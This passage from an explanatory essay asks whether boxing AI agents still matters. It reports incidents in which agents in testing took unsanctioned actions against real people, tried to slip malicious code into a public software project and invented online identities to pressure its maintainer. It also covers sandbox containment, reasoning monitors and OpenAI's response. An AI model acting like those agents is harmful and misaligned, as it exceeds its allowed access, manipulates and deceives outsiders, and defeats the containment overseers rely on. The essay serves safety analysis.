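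The two readings are more compatible than they sound. Missing safeguards and impossible tasks explain well why the attack happened at OpenAI in July 2026. But the attack still showed what the agents were able and willing to do under those conditions, and other developers will eventually create similar conditions by accident, as Anthropic's partner did with a single connection.

### Does boxing still matter?

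A more basic objection is that boxes no longer matter, because developers now deliberately give most AI agents internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also runs some tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what models could do in the wrong hands, according to its *Incident Report*. In one such test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds that they seem to have caused no real-world harm.

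For products, the objection is largely right. Studying how isolated systems fail will not make an agent that reads email and buys things safe. But the reasoning about sequences and receivers applies even more strongly to connected agents, because they have many more receivers. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents in the British test tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer was meant to do something harmful without knowing who was asking, much as the paid helper with the vials was in Yudkowsky's scenario.

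Boxes still matter a lot in testing, where developers often switch off the other safeguards. The sandbox may then be the only barrier left, which is close to relying on simple boxing. Anthropic acknowledges that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the containment works.

In response, OpenAI is giving risky work more isolated sandboxes with less internet access, and it no longer relies on sandboxes alone. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It also rewards models in training for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
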